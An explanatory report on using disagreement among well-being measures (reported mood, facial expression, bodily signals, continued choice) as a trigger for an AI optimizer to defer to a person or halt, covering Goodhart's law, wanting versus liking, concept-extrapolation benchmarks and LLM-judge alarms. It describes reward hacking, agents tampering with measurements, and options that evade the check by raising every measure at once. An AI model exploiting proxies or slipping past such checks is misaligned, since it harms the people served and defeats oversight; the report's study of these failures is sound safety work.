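# Disagreement among well-being measures as a signal to ask a person or stop optimizing

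## Background: measures of happiness, optimization and the disagreement check

A disagreement check is a proposed safeguard for an AI system meant to improve people's well-being. It compares the system's measures of how people are doing, such as what they report, their facial expressions and what they keep choosing. While the measures move together, the system keeps pursuing high scores. When they diverge, it hands the decision to a person, acts more cautiously, or stops. The proposal draws on older work by economists and computer scientists on what happens when an institution or a machine pursues a number that stands in for a goal. It also draws on work by psychologists, who have documented people who keep choosing things that give them little or no pleasure.

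### Why a system works from measures

Happiness is a feeling that no instrument can measure directly, but a system that has to choose between actions needs numbers to compare. AI Safety Book's *Happiness*, part of an online textbook, uses the term "wellbeing function" for a rule that gives every available action a value for its effect on human well-being. Whoever builds one has to decide how to weigh an hour of dull study today against later happiness, and how much, if at all, the happiness of future people counts. Scale also makes a general function difficult to build, because it would have to cover billions of lives. The textbook cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's estimate that a seventy-year life holds about half a billion waking moments of three seconds each.

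Researchers have built narrower versions. One model ranks video clips by how pleasant viewers found them. Another scores written scenarios. In a trolley problem, it gave −4.6 to pulling the lever, which makes the train hit one person, and −7.9 to leaving the lever alone, which lets the train hit three. The order seems sensible, but the model learned from annotators' ratings of described situations, so its output predicts a rating. That output is a measure, or proxy, which means an observable quantity that stands in for well-being. The target is the well-being that the measure ought to track.

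Four measures are enough to show the problem. Reported mood is a person's own rating of how they feel. Facial expression can be scored from video and has long been used to study pleasure. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recount that infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and that apes, monkeys and rats react similarly. A bodily signal, such as heart rate, can be measured without asking the person anything. The choice to continue is whether someone carries on with an activity, or comes back to it, when free to stop.

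All four measures can mislead. Arbital's *Happiness maximizer* recalls an early proposal to train an AI to recognize pictures of smiling faces and to treat those pictures as its reward. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the researcher Stuart Armstrong described the standard failure in a similar case, where an AI that learned from videos of happy people fills the universe with videos of happy people. Faces and bodies can also differ from reports without any manipulation. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, argues that emotions are processes with objectively detectable features and can occur with or without a subjective feeling. Choices can mislead because people procrastinate, overeat and drink in ways that leave them worse off. AI Safety Book gives this as its reason for thinking that a system might help them, but it is also a reason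 not to learn happiness from what they choose.

### Wanting and liking

Choices and pleasure can diverge because they depend on different brain processes. Liking is the pleasure of having a reward. Wanting, in the technical sense that Robinson and Berridge call incentive salience, is the pull that a reward and its cues exert on attention and action. In their theory, dopamine systems deep in the brain produce wanting but not liking. Repeated, intermittent drug use makes those systems more reactive in some vulnerable people, and the change lasts for months or years. Wanting then grows while liking stays the same or declines.

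Some of the evidence lines up closely with the four measures. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions never chose to eat or pursue any reward, yet their facial expressions still showed normal liking when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. In an experiment with cocaine users, choice changed without a change in reported mood or a bodily signal. The users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They reported that both buttons were worthless, and the dose had no detectable cardiovascular effect, but they still pressed the cocaine button more often. Similarly, in a ten-year study, people who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

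How often wanting and liking diverge outside addiction matters for a system that serves ordinary users. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, a review of why such measures often predict behaviour poorly, holds that the two should generally rise and fall together, with addiction as the most prominent exception. Edmund Rolls goes further in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. He argues that the dissociation is only apparent, because the same specification of a reward explains both why an animal works for it and what the animal feels on getting it. Researchers also disagree about drugs. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) defend incentive-sensitization theory against critics who point to brain scans in which heroin produced a high but no measurable dopamine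 release.

That last dispute is mostly about mechanism, and a disagreement check relies only on the observation that what people choose and what they enjoy sometimes differ. Robinson and Berridge make a more relevant claim, that some people with gambling, eating or pornography problems show a similar pattern without any drug. If they are right, the choice to continue is a usable measure for most people most of the time but a bad one for a minority, who may also be the heaviest users of whatever the system offers.

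### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when someone relies on it to control events. AI papers such as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) usually state the law more loosely, saying that a proxy stops measuring well once it becomes the optimization target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) found the term too loose and distinguished four mechanisms that it covers.

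- Regressional: the measure equals the target plus noise, so whoever picks the highest reading also picks lucky noise, and the true value tends to fall short of the reading.
- Extremal: strong selection leads into situations unlike those in which anyone checked the measure, where the old relationship may not hold, much as a wind gauge can under-read in winds beyond its design limits.
- Causal: the optimizer's own intervention breaks the link between measure and target, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them.
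- Adversarial: another agent with different goals works on the measure, as people in colonial India supposedly did when they bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

The regressional effect is the mildest of the four and the only one that occurs whatever measure is chosen. If the target and the noise both follow a bell curve around zero with the same spread, an option that scores 2 on the measure has an expected true value of 1. The other three effects can be worse, because they can make a high score uninformative about the target. Manheim and Garrabrant model a single measure and mention only in a footnote that the dynamics are similar with several. The hope behind a disagreement check is that comparing several measures reveals something that one measure cannot.

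Armstrong illustrates the basis for that hope with a toy case, also from AXRP. An AI learns from images of smiling people with the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The expression and the word always match, so the data don't show which one the reward is about. The AI then gains the ability to change the text, and unsmiling faces labelled "happy" begin to appear. The two features now conflict on exactly the images the AI has tampered with. Armstrong proposes that the AI should notice this conflict and generate several candidate interpretations of its goal, whereas an ordinary system would continue with one.

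*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats it as a sign of overoptimization when the proxy score rises from one step to the next while independently assessed performance falls. The paper cautions that this criterion misses some cases, since an exploit can be present from the start or can raise the proxy without changing real quality. This report therefore uses a slightly broader term, proxy failure, for any case in which the combined score of the measures rises and the target does not.

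### The basic design

To set up a disagreement check, the designer first puts the measures on a common scale, such as standard deviations above a person's baseline, because a mood rating and a heart rate can't be compared in raw units. For each option, the system then predicts or records every measure and averages them into a combined score. It also computes their disagreement, most simply as their spread around that average. A rule called the trigger compares the disagreement with a threshold to determine the response. Below the threshold, the system chooses by score as before. Above it, the system defers the decision to a person, switches to a fallback policy (a more cautious way of acting), or halts, which means it stops optimizing, or stops acting at all, until someone restarts it.

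Similar designs already exist, but they compare automated judges of AI output rather than measures of happiness. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical questions, using two other language models as judges to score every answer against a list of criteria. When the two scores differed by more than 30% of the scale's range, as they did for about 5% of answers, the answer had no influence on training. The trained model scored 0.347 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 0.307 when training used the plain average of the two judges' scores and 0.339 when it used the best single judge. The comparison with plain averaging is the most informative because the judges were the same and only the filter differed. However, another language model graded the benchmark, so the gain shows only that this model rated the answers higher.

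Other work responds to disagreement in different ways. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, sends a case to human review when its automated judges assign materially different outcomes. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers the reward gradually as estimates diverge, so there is no sharp line between acting and stopping. The method depends on Singha's stated assumption that the expected size of the proxy's error is at most some quantity that grows with the disagreement, which means the error has to be small where the estimates agree closely. Every version of the check that treats agreement as permission to proceed needs a similar assumption.

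### Four options

The following example and its numbers are invented. A system can offer a person one of four things. Steady help is practical support that the person enjoys. Compulsive use involves an app that the person cannot put down but does not much like. Grief support is painful while it lasts, but the person keeps coming back and it does them good. The last option is a drug that raises the score on every well-being measure but harms the person. Scores and true effects are both in standard deviations above baseline, though no real system could look up the true effects.

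| Option | Reported mood | Facial expression | Bodily signal | Choice to continue | Mean | Spread | True effect | Trigger at a spread of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady help | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.11 | +1 | Correct pass |
| Compulsive use | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 1.35 | −1 | Correct alarm |
| Grief support | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 1.15 | +1 | False alarm |
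| Drug | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 | Miss |

The spread is the population standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For compulsive use, the four distances are −0.75, −1.25, −0.25 and 2.25. Their squares average about 1.81, so the spread is about 1.35. That exceeds 1, so the trigger fires, correctly, because the mean has risen while the person is worse off. The spread for grief support also exceeds 1, but this is a false alarm because there is no proxy failure. The drug is a miss, meaning a proxy failure that does not fire the trigger, because its error moves all four measures the same way and leaves no spread.

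With equal weights, the check does not prevent the worst outcome here. A system that took the highest mean would choose the drug with or without the check, because the trigger removes only compulsive use and grief support. Without the drug, it would choose steady help either way. The trigger on compulsive use matters when the weights are unequal. If a company gave the choice to continue half of the total weight and split the rest evenly, compulsive use would score 1.5 and steady help 1.0, so the trigger would prevent a mistake. The drug also breaks Singha's stated assumption. Its reading is 3 and its true effect is −1, so the error is 4 at a spread of zero. Any bound that grows with disagreement and covers this case must allow errors of 4 everywhere, which makes it useless for judging what is safe.

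This raises three questions. The first is reliability, or how much we can infer about the target from a given level of disagreement. Compulsive use and grief support have similar profiles, with a low face score and a high choice to continue, but opposite true effects. The second is where to set the threshold. A threshold of 1.25 would flag compulsive use and not grief support, but only someone who knew the true effects would know to set it there, and no threshold above zero would flag the drug. The third is evasion, or whether a system that searches hard for high scores under such a check will tend to end up with options like the drug, which raise every measure together.

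## What counts as disagreement between measures of well-being

The spread in the basic design captures only the gaps between a single option's scores. Measures can also disagree by moving in opposite directions, ranking options differently or favouring different actions, and the system should respond differently to each kind of disagreement.

### A common scale

The basic design expresses every reading in standard deviations above the person's baseline. Suppose someone's mood averages 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and their resting heart rate averages 70 with a standard deviation of 5. A mood of 7 becomes +1, and a heart rate of 65 becomes −1, or +1 if the designer counts a slower pulse as better.

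That choice of sign needs evidence, since a slow pulse can accompany either contentment or gloom. Dividing by the standard deviation also assumes that an unusual day for mood matters as much as an equally unusual day for heart rate. A person whose mood hardly changes would get a large score from a small improvement.

Comparing directions or rankings doesn't require a common scale. The designer only has to know which end of each measure is good, because stretching a scale doesn't change which of two readings is higher. The designer does need a common scale to judge how large a gap is or to average the measures into a combined score.

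### Four kinds of disagreement

The examples below use the invented scores for steady help, compulsive use, grief support and the drug.

| Kind | Two measures disagree when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Level | One option has different scores on them | Compulsive use scores 3.0 on choice to continue and −0.5 on facial expression |
| Direction of change | One rises and the other falls over the same period | When a person goes from baseline to compulsive use, choice to continue rises by 3.0 and facial expression falls by 0.5 |
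| Ranking | Option A beats option B on one and loses to it on the other | Grief support beats steady help on choice to continue (1.5 to 1.1) and loses on reported mood (−1.0 to 1.0) |
| Option chosen | No option comes first on both | Without the drug, compulsive use comes first on choice to continue and steady help comes first on reported mood |

These kinds of disagreement can occur separately. The scores for steady help differ by up to 0.3, but all four are above baseline, so the measures disagree slightly in level and not in direction. Scores of +0.1 and −0.1 disagree in direction even though the gap is trivial. Rankings can also conflict without affecting the choice. If the drug is available, it comes first on every measure, though it ties with compulsive use on the measure of choice to continue. The measures rank the other three options differently, but those differences don't affect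 a system that takes only the top option.

The system has to act differently only when the measures disagree about which option is best. If one option comes first on every measure, it also comes first on any weighted average of them, provided that no weight is negative, so the designer can be wrong about the weights without affecting the decision. When different measures put different options first, the choice depends on the weights, which can't be derived from the measures. For example, without the drug, compulsive use overtakes steady help once choice to continue carries just over 32% of the weight and the other measures split the rest evenly.

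The other kinds of disagreement can still be useful warnings. Suppose the system can offer only compulsive use, which harms the person, or grief support, which helps. Compulsive use scores higher on all four measures, so the measures agree on what to choose. A designer who looked only at that choice would miss that the measures disagree in level and direction. Compulsive use has a gap of 3.5 between its highest and lowest scores, and choice to continue rises while facial expression falls.

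### Noise, real differences and exploitation

A gap between measures can have three sources. The first is noise, or random error, such as a low mood rating from someone who slept badly. If two measures track the same state and each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Averaging 25 independent readings of each measure would cut that to about 0.14.

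A real difference arises when the measures track different things, and more readings won't remove it because both measures may be accurate. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) give the example of death in *Concept Extrapolation*. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart always went with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Then surgeons learned to restart hearts. A police AI using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing deaths. A stopped heart and permanent unresponsiveness had always been different things, and new technology exposed the difference without anyone tampering with the measure. Franklin and colleagues call this "model splintering", and they call carrying a concept safely into the new situation "concept extrapolation".

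Exploitation means raising one measure of well-being without improving well-being itself. A company that tunes an app for return visits may get users to choose it more often while they enjoy it less. The gap between the measures should then grow as the system optimizes harder and shrink when it stops, so a designer can test for exploitation. The test isn't conclusive, because a more capable system may also find options like grief support, which reveal a real difference between comfort and benefit for the first time.

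### Income, daily feeling and life evaluation

Research on income shows how hard it can be to tell a real difference from a fault in a measure. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of US residents. Respondents rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10 and reported which emotions they had felt the day before. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy in Their Daily Lives?* summarizes the finding that, above about $75,000 a year, higher income predicted better life evaluations but no better daily feeling.

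If that finding is right, a system that compared the two measures would detect a larger gap between them at higher incomes, even if nobody had manipulated either one. The finding comes from comparing different people at different incomes, so it doesn't establish what happens to one person who gets a raise.

Later evidence complicated the finding. In *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), Killingsworth used more than a million reports from people in the US of how they felt at the time. Well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with the same gain, both below and above $80,000. Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed these data with Mellers in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), and found that the flattening exists but only among the least happy 20% of people. For that group, according to Wharton's online journal, Knowledge at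 Wharton, happiness rises with income up to $100,000 and then stops. It rises steadily for people in the middle, and faster above $100,000 for the happiest. Deaton took no part in the reanalysis and, according to the paper, should not be assumed to endorse it.

Killingsworth and colleagues attribute part of the original result to a ceiling effect. The Gallup questions about emotions could not distinguish degrees of happiness, so they missed further improvement among people who were already fairly happy. Collecting more responses reduces noise but not a ceiling effect, and converting the answers to standard deviations doesn't recover the lost detail, so a ceiling effect can look like a real difference. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a longitudinal study of 33 European countries, used graded questions about several emotions and found a consistent link between national income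 and emotional well-being. It suggests that poor measurement may partly explain earlier weak results.

Some of the difference between feeling and evaluation still seems to be real. *Association of experienced and evaluative well-being with health in nine countries* compared life evaluations with net affect, which is positive feeling minus negative feeling. Ghana and South Africa had the best net affect, while Finland had the highest life evaluation. Whether this conflict matters depends on the decision. It matters to someone looking for the country doing best, but less to someone looking for the country doing worst, because Russia ranked last on life evaluation and among the bottom three on net affect.

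### Choice and predicted happiness

The option people say they would choose can differ even from the one they themselves predict would make them happier. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a national telephone sample and Cornell students. Respondents read about pairs of hypothetical options, such as a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one that paid $140,000 and allowed 6 hours. They said which option they would choose and which they thought would give them greater well-being.

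The two answers matched about 83% of the time. Mistakes in answering probably explain some of the mismatches, but not all, because the mismatches were systematic. In some scenarios, for example, more people would choose the higher income than expected to be happier with it. Random mistakes that were equally common on both questions would leave the two totals about the same. Benjamin and colleagues found that people's choices also reflected what they expected for their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status.

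Choice and happiness conflicted in the remaining 17% of answers with no optimizer acting on either measure, so some disagreement is normal. The figure doesn't estimate how often the two conflict in daily life, because the choices were hypothetical and the researchers wrote many of the scenarios to set happiness against something else that people value. Still, a system that consulted a person at every mismatch would have done so for about one answer in six here. A sensible trigger would therefore respond to disagreement beyond what is usual for that person and those measures.

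### Noticing that a goal has two readings

So far, the designer has known what the measures are, but a system that learns its goal from examples may have two measures mixed together without anyone noticing. Arbital calls this an inductive ambiguity, meaning that more than one simple concept fits the training data. Its example is an old fable about a network trained to find tanks in photographs. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and the rest on cloudy days, so the network learned to detect sunshine.

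Asking a person for help doesn't solve this by itself. A system that already assumes the concept is brightness will ask about pictures of middling brightness. The user will answer that they contain no tanks, and the system will only get better at detecting sunshine. It needs to ask about a picture on which the two concepts conflict, such as a tank on a cloudy day, and to do that it has to notice that there are two concepts. In a comment on the Arbital page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests that a moderately sophisticated system could work out the ambiguity by predicting how a person would answer. He thinks it is harder to get the system to care about asking.

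Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* turned Stuart Armstrong's example of smiling faces and captions into a test, called HappyFaces. Aligned AI is the company where Armstrong developed the idea. The test has three sets of images:

- In the labelled training set, face and word always match.
- The unlabelled set contains all four combinations of face and word, but the algorithm doesn't know which image belongs to which combination.
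- The validation set has equal numbers of the four combinations.

The algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. Both fit the labelled images perfectly, so only the unlabelled images can separate them. Asking a person to label one image where the classifiers disagree is then enough to settle which one to use on all the others. If the person labels an unsmiling face with "HAPPY" written on it as sad, the goal was to read expressions.

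A low mix rate (the share of unlabelled images on which face and word conflict) makes the task harder because the algorithm has fewer examples of the difference. Aligned AI set two targets: the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy, and average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%. The best reported results were 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and 0.903 for the average.

Those scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier can score 0.75 while guessing on half of the validation images. In the other half, the faces and words match, and any classifier that learned the training set gets those right. An algorithm that bases both of its classifications on the caption also averages 75%, since it scores 100% on words and 50% on expressions. If performance on the matching images is perfect, a score of 0.925 means about 85% accuracy on the conflicting ones,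 where guessing gives 50%.

### How the algorithms find a second reading

Aligned AI compared its own methods with the one in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022). In that paper's running example, the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier could use either the animal or the background. The method's first stage trains a network with several outputs, each of which must label the training images correctly. It also penalizes mutual information between the outputs on unlabelled images, which pushes them to be statistically independent. Training them only to disagree wouldn't be enough, because a classifier that gives the opposite answer to another still relies on the same feature.

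In the second stage, the method ranks the unlabelled images by how far apart the outputs are on each one, gets labels for the top few, and keeps the output that gets the most right. On images that join a handwritten digit to a car or truck, one label was enough to find the better of two outputs.

The first stage is essential. Lee and colleagues tested the method on photographs in which land birds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water during training. On the hardest combination of bird and background, it reached 82.4% accuracy, while two independently trained networks with the same procedure for choosing between them reached 36.0%. Both networks tended to learn the same shortcut, so there was little useful disagreement to ask about. For well-being, this suggests that two models of happiness trained separately on the same data may agree because they share a mistake.

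The method works best when the true mix rate is near 50%, because two independent classifiers disagree on half the images if each label is equally common. At a mix rate of 10%, it pushes the classifiers to disagree on many images where the real features match. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, confirmed that accuracy depends on the mix rate. They also tested D-BAT, a rival method that rewards disagreement on every unlabelled image and works best when the features always conflict. Both methods lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy away from their best conditions. Adding more than two classifiers brought no meaningful improvement.

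*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) defines the mix rate of two concepts as the probability that they give different answers on a new input. ACE, a later method, handles low mix rates better and needs only an assumed minimum for the rate. It finds the unlabelled images on which the two classifiers already disagree most, up to that minimum share, and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on them. The other unlabelled images don't affect this part of the training.

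Across six datasets, excluding HappyFaces, ACE with an assumed minimum conflict rate of 10% beat the other methods when the true rate was 10%. With a minimum of 50%, it did best at true rates of 50% and above but poorly below that. A designer therefore still has to know roughly how often the readings conflict. Daniels and colleagues propose estimating this by trying a range of minimums and tracking the loss on held-out data, but they call their cut-off somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that classifiers can learn to disagree over features unrelated to the intended goal.

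Daniels and colleagues' most relevant experiment for a disagreement check tested whether a model could detect tampering. The model learned from cases in which a set of measurements was always accurate, then had to separate real successes from fake ones in cases where an agent might have tampered with the measurements. ACE treated the measurements as a single combined signal and ignored any disagreement among them. It came within one percentage point of the best method on one dataset and beat the standard baselines on the other, though the best method stayed ahead on both. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ignoring disagreement in this way could help against an agent sophisticated enough never to leave traces of a failed attempt. The experiment used small language models and two benchmark datasets, so the result is an early sign at most.

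### Objections to HappyFaces

Commenters on Aligned AI's post questioned what the benchmark measures. One argued that it is a clustering problem. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, find the two that match the training data, and build the two classifiers from the two possible ways of assigning the remaining groups. He expected this simple version to score poorly, but thought a poor score would suggest that two classifiers may not be enough. Armstrong made a related point on AXRP. In an image of two zeros, one above the other, people see two features, but a classifier could use every curve of each digit as a feature. The features worth separating depend on what varies in the unlabelled data. If mood and facial expression never conflict in a well-being system's data, nothing in that data would lead the system to treat them as separate features.

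Another commenter noted that existing bird photographs, filtered so that bird and background always match, would be an equally hard and more natural test. A third objection was that a contestant could crop the images and train one classifier on the face and the other on the text. Aligned AI replied that this would be cheating, because it uses human knowledge of what the features are. The commenter who had raised clustering answered that a buyer of a safety product would want that knowledge built in. The company agreed that engineers should have it, and described HappyFaces as a toy model of a tool to help them when features unexpectedly stop occurring together after deployment.

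A designer who lists reported mood, facial expression, a bodily signal and the choice to continue has already separated these measures, so the system doesn't have to discover that they are different. Methods like ACE would be more useful within a single measure, for instance if a model of facial expression had learned to recognize party decorations as well as smiles.

### The experience machine

Sometimes every measure agrees, but people still dispute whether anything has gone wrong. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience they wanted. The person would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would have reason to refuse, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not only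 to feel as if they do.

Suppose a system offers someone this machine. They report an excellent mood, their face and body show pleasure, and at each break they choose to go back in. The scores could match the drug's, with a mean of 3 and a spread of 0. The drug example stipulated that the drug was harmful, but to decide whether the machine is a proxy failure, the designer needs a theory of what well-being is.

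On a hedonist theory, well-being is pleasure and the absence of pain. If the experience machine gives a person more pleasure over a lifetime than the alternatives, that person is better off and the measures are right. A hedonist can accept that many people would refuse to plug in, because a refusal may reflect concern for something else, such as duty to family, or a mistake about what is good for oneself. Benjamin and colleagues' respondents also sometimes preferred the option they expected to bring them less well-being.

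A desire-based theory holds that people are well off to the extent that they get what they want. Someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get that from an experience machine that makes them seem to write one, however pleased they are, unless all they wanted was the experience. The hardest case is a person who wanted to write before plugging in and after two years wants only to stay. A desire theorist then has to specify whether the desire that counts is the earlier one, the later one, or the one the person would have with full information.

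Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. The experience machine supplies only the appearance of these goods. Pleasure is usually on the list too, so whether the machine is better for someone depends on how much weight pleasure gets against the goods they would lose. Even an objective-list theorist might recommend the machine to someone with a short and painful life ahead.

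A designer could add a fifth measure, such as whether the person's beliefs about their own life are true. The machine would then score well on four measures and badly on one, and the spread would rise. The resulting trigger would be correct under an objective-list theory that gives great weight to knowledge, but a false alarm under a hedonist theory.

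## What disagreement proves and what agreement leaves open

Compulsive use scored 3.0 on the choice to continue and −0.5 on facial expression. If both numbers are readings of the same person's well-being, they can't both be right. Every disagreement check relies on this argument, which has three premises:

1. The measures are readings of the same quantity.
2. They are on a common scale.
3. They differ by more than noise can explain.

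At least one measure is therefore wrong. The two readings are 3.5 apart, so at least one of them is off by 1.75 or more, whatever the true value is.

With more than two measures, a simple identity does the same job. The average squared error of the measures equals their squared spread plus the squared error of their mean. The invented options from the basic design give these values:

| Option | Squared spread | Squared error of the mean | Average squared error |
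|---|---|---|---|
| Steady help | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Compulsive use | 1.81 | 3.06 | 4.88 |
| Grief support | 1.31 | 1.56 | 2.88 |
| Drug | 0 | 16 | 16 |

A system can compute only the squared spread, because the other two columns require the true effect. Disagreement therefore sets a lower limit, but no upper limit, on how wrong the measures are. For the drug, the lower limit is 0 and the actual figure is 16.

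The argument also holds for grief support, even though it was a false alarm. The measures are wrong about grief support, but their mean is too low rather than too high. Disagreement is evidence of error in the measures, and proxy failure is only one possible result of that error.

The argument also doesn't show which measure is wrong. In both compulsive use and grief support, the choice to continue is well above the other three readings, but it is the least accurate of the four for compulsive use, with an error of 4, and the most accurate for grief support, with an error of 0.5. Discarding the outlier would therefore help in the case of compulsive use and do harm in the case of grief support.

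### Whether the measures track the same thing

The weakest of the three premises is that all the measures track the same quantity. If choosing to continue an activity measures wanting and facial expression measures liking, the two could give different results for compulsive use and both be exactly right.

Drug studies in people support the distinction between wanting and liking. Berridge reports that L-DOPA, a medication that produces surges of dopamine in the brain, does not raise ordinary people's ratings of pleasure. Dopamine surges from L-DOPA or amphetamine correlate poorly with how much people say they like the drug, but they do correlate with how much more of it people say they want. In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, healthy young volunteers rated how much they wanted and liked everyday items such as batteries and candles. Naltrexone, which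 blocks opioid receptors, lowered the wanting ratings. A well-being system could also ask for the two ratings separately, to check whether a gap between choice and mood comes from wanting.

When wanting and liking rise and fall together, a designer can use a person's choice to continue to estimate how much they like something. A large gap between that estimate and another measure of liking then points to a fault. This method fails in addiction, where a designer most needs the check.

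A defender of the argument can revise the premise. A system that averages four measures into a well-being score treats each one as a measure of well-being, whatever it directly measures. A score of 3.0 can accurately reflect how much a person wants something but still misstate their well-being. With this revision, disagreement shows that the designer is wrong to use at least one of the measures as a measure of well-being. The designer has to drop that measure, give it less weight, or decide what well-being includes.

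The repair doesn't work if well-being has several parts. On an objective-list theory, a grieving person may be low in pleasure and high in friendship, and separate measures of the two could both be accurate. The average then summarizes the parts, so the measures needn't equal it. A gap in this case describes the person's situation and doesn't prove that a measure is wrong. The designer may still want to consult someone, but about values rather than a faulty instrument.

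### Scale and noise

Converting every reading to standard deviations doesn't guarantee a common scale. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), a preprint about AI models that score other models' answers, distinguishes a measure's overall calibration from its offset in a particular situation. A camera might read faces correctly on average but still read everyone at a funeral as unhappy. Suppose it reads every option 1 standard deviation too low there, while the other three measures have no offset. This adds an average of about 0.19 to each option's squared spread. It also lowers every option's mean by 0.25, so the ranking stays the same. The trigger may therefore fire more often even though the system's choice is no worse.

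Afrin and Shihab also warn against using ranks as a shared scale, because one place in a ranking may be a large difference on one measure and a trivial one on another. They recommend learning the conversion to a common scale from cases where all the measures share a calibration target. For happiness, the designer would need to know some people's well-being from outside evidence before comparing the measures.

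The gap of 3.5 for compulsive use is five times the standard deviation of 0.7 in the earlier example, so noise of that size is not a plausible explanation. A gap of about 2.1, three times the standard deviation, could be noise if the system examines many options. If the errors follow a bell curve, chance alone produces a gap at least that large in about one of every 370 options, or two or three in 1,000.

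### The no-knowledge alarm

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, turns the argument into a procedure that needs neither a common scale nor an estimate of noise. It applies to graders who choose from a fixed set of labels. If two graders give different answers to a question with one right answer, they can't both be perfect. The procedure extends this to lower standards, such as requiring every grader to be more than 50% correct on every label. It searches for an answer key under which all the graders would meet the standard. If there is none, at least one grader falls short, and the user learns this without knowing any of the right answers.

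His example uses MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers. For each of 25 pairs, two graders judged answer A better, answer B better, or the two tied. One grader was GPT-4 and the other was the majority vote of the benchmark's creators. His two papers on the example differ on which grader gave which judgments, so the table numbers the graders instead of naming them.

| | Grader 2: A | Grader 2: B | Grader 2: tie | Total |
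|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1: A | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Grader 1: B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Grader 1: tie | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 4 | 18 | 3 | 25 |

The procedure checks all 351 ways to divide 25 right answers among the three labels. If all 25 were A, grader 1 could have at most 5 correct. If there were 8 As, 9 Bs and 8 ties, grader 2, who called only three ties, could have at most 3 of the 8 ties correct. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that no division allows both graders to be more than 50% correct on every label.

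His own counts contradict this. If grader 2's answers are the key, grader 2 is perfect and grader 1 gets 3 of 4 As, 10 of 18 Bs and all 3 ties right. Both graders are then more than half right in every category, so an alarm set at 50% should not go off. The companion paper, Corrada-Emmanuel's *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), claims that any threshold above 46% would trigger the alarm, which the same key also disproves.

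The method still works at a higher standard, where it shows that no key lets both graders be more than two-thirds correct on every label. A grader who used a label *n* times can be more than two-thirds correct on it only if the key contains it fewer than 1.5 × *n* times. The lower of the two graders' counts is 4 for A, 10 for B and 3 for ties, so the key could contain at most 5 As, 14 Bs and 4 ties. That makes 23 answers, but the test has 25. Two-thirds is the exact limit, because a key with 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties gives both graders at least two-thirds on every label.

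Judged against the majority votes of human experts, grader 1 was right on 25% of the As and grader 2 on 14% of the ties. As with the squared spread, the alarm sets a lower bound on the error, and the actual error can be much larger.

The example uses only each grader's totals, which hides some conflicts. Two graders might each answer "A" ten times and "tie" ten times but never agree on a question. Their totals match, but comparing their answers question by question shows that at most one grader can be right each time, so they can't both be right more than half the time.

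A designer could apply the alarm to well-being by treating each measure as a grader that picks the better of two options. This assumes each comparison has a right answer. MT-Bench's human experts agreed only about 80% of the time, and Corrada-Emmanuel accepts that the alarm may fire because no correct answer key exists. He suggests that researchers who build a key from experts' votes should report how accurate those experts could all have been, given how they disagreed. For the experience machine, a hedonist and an objective-list theorist would write different keys, and the alarm can't show which is correct.

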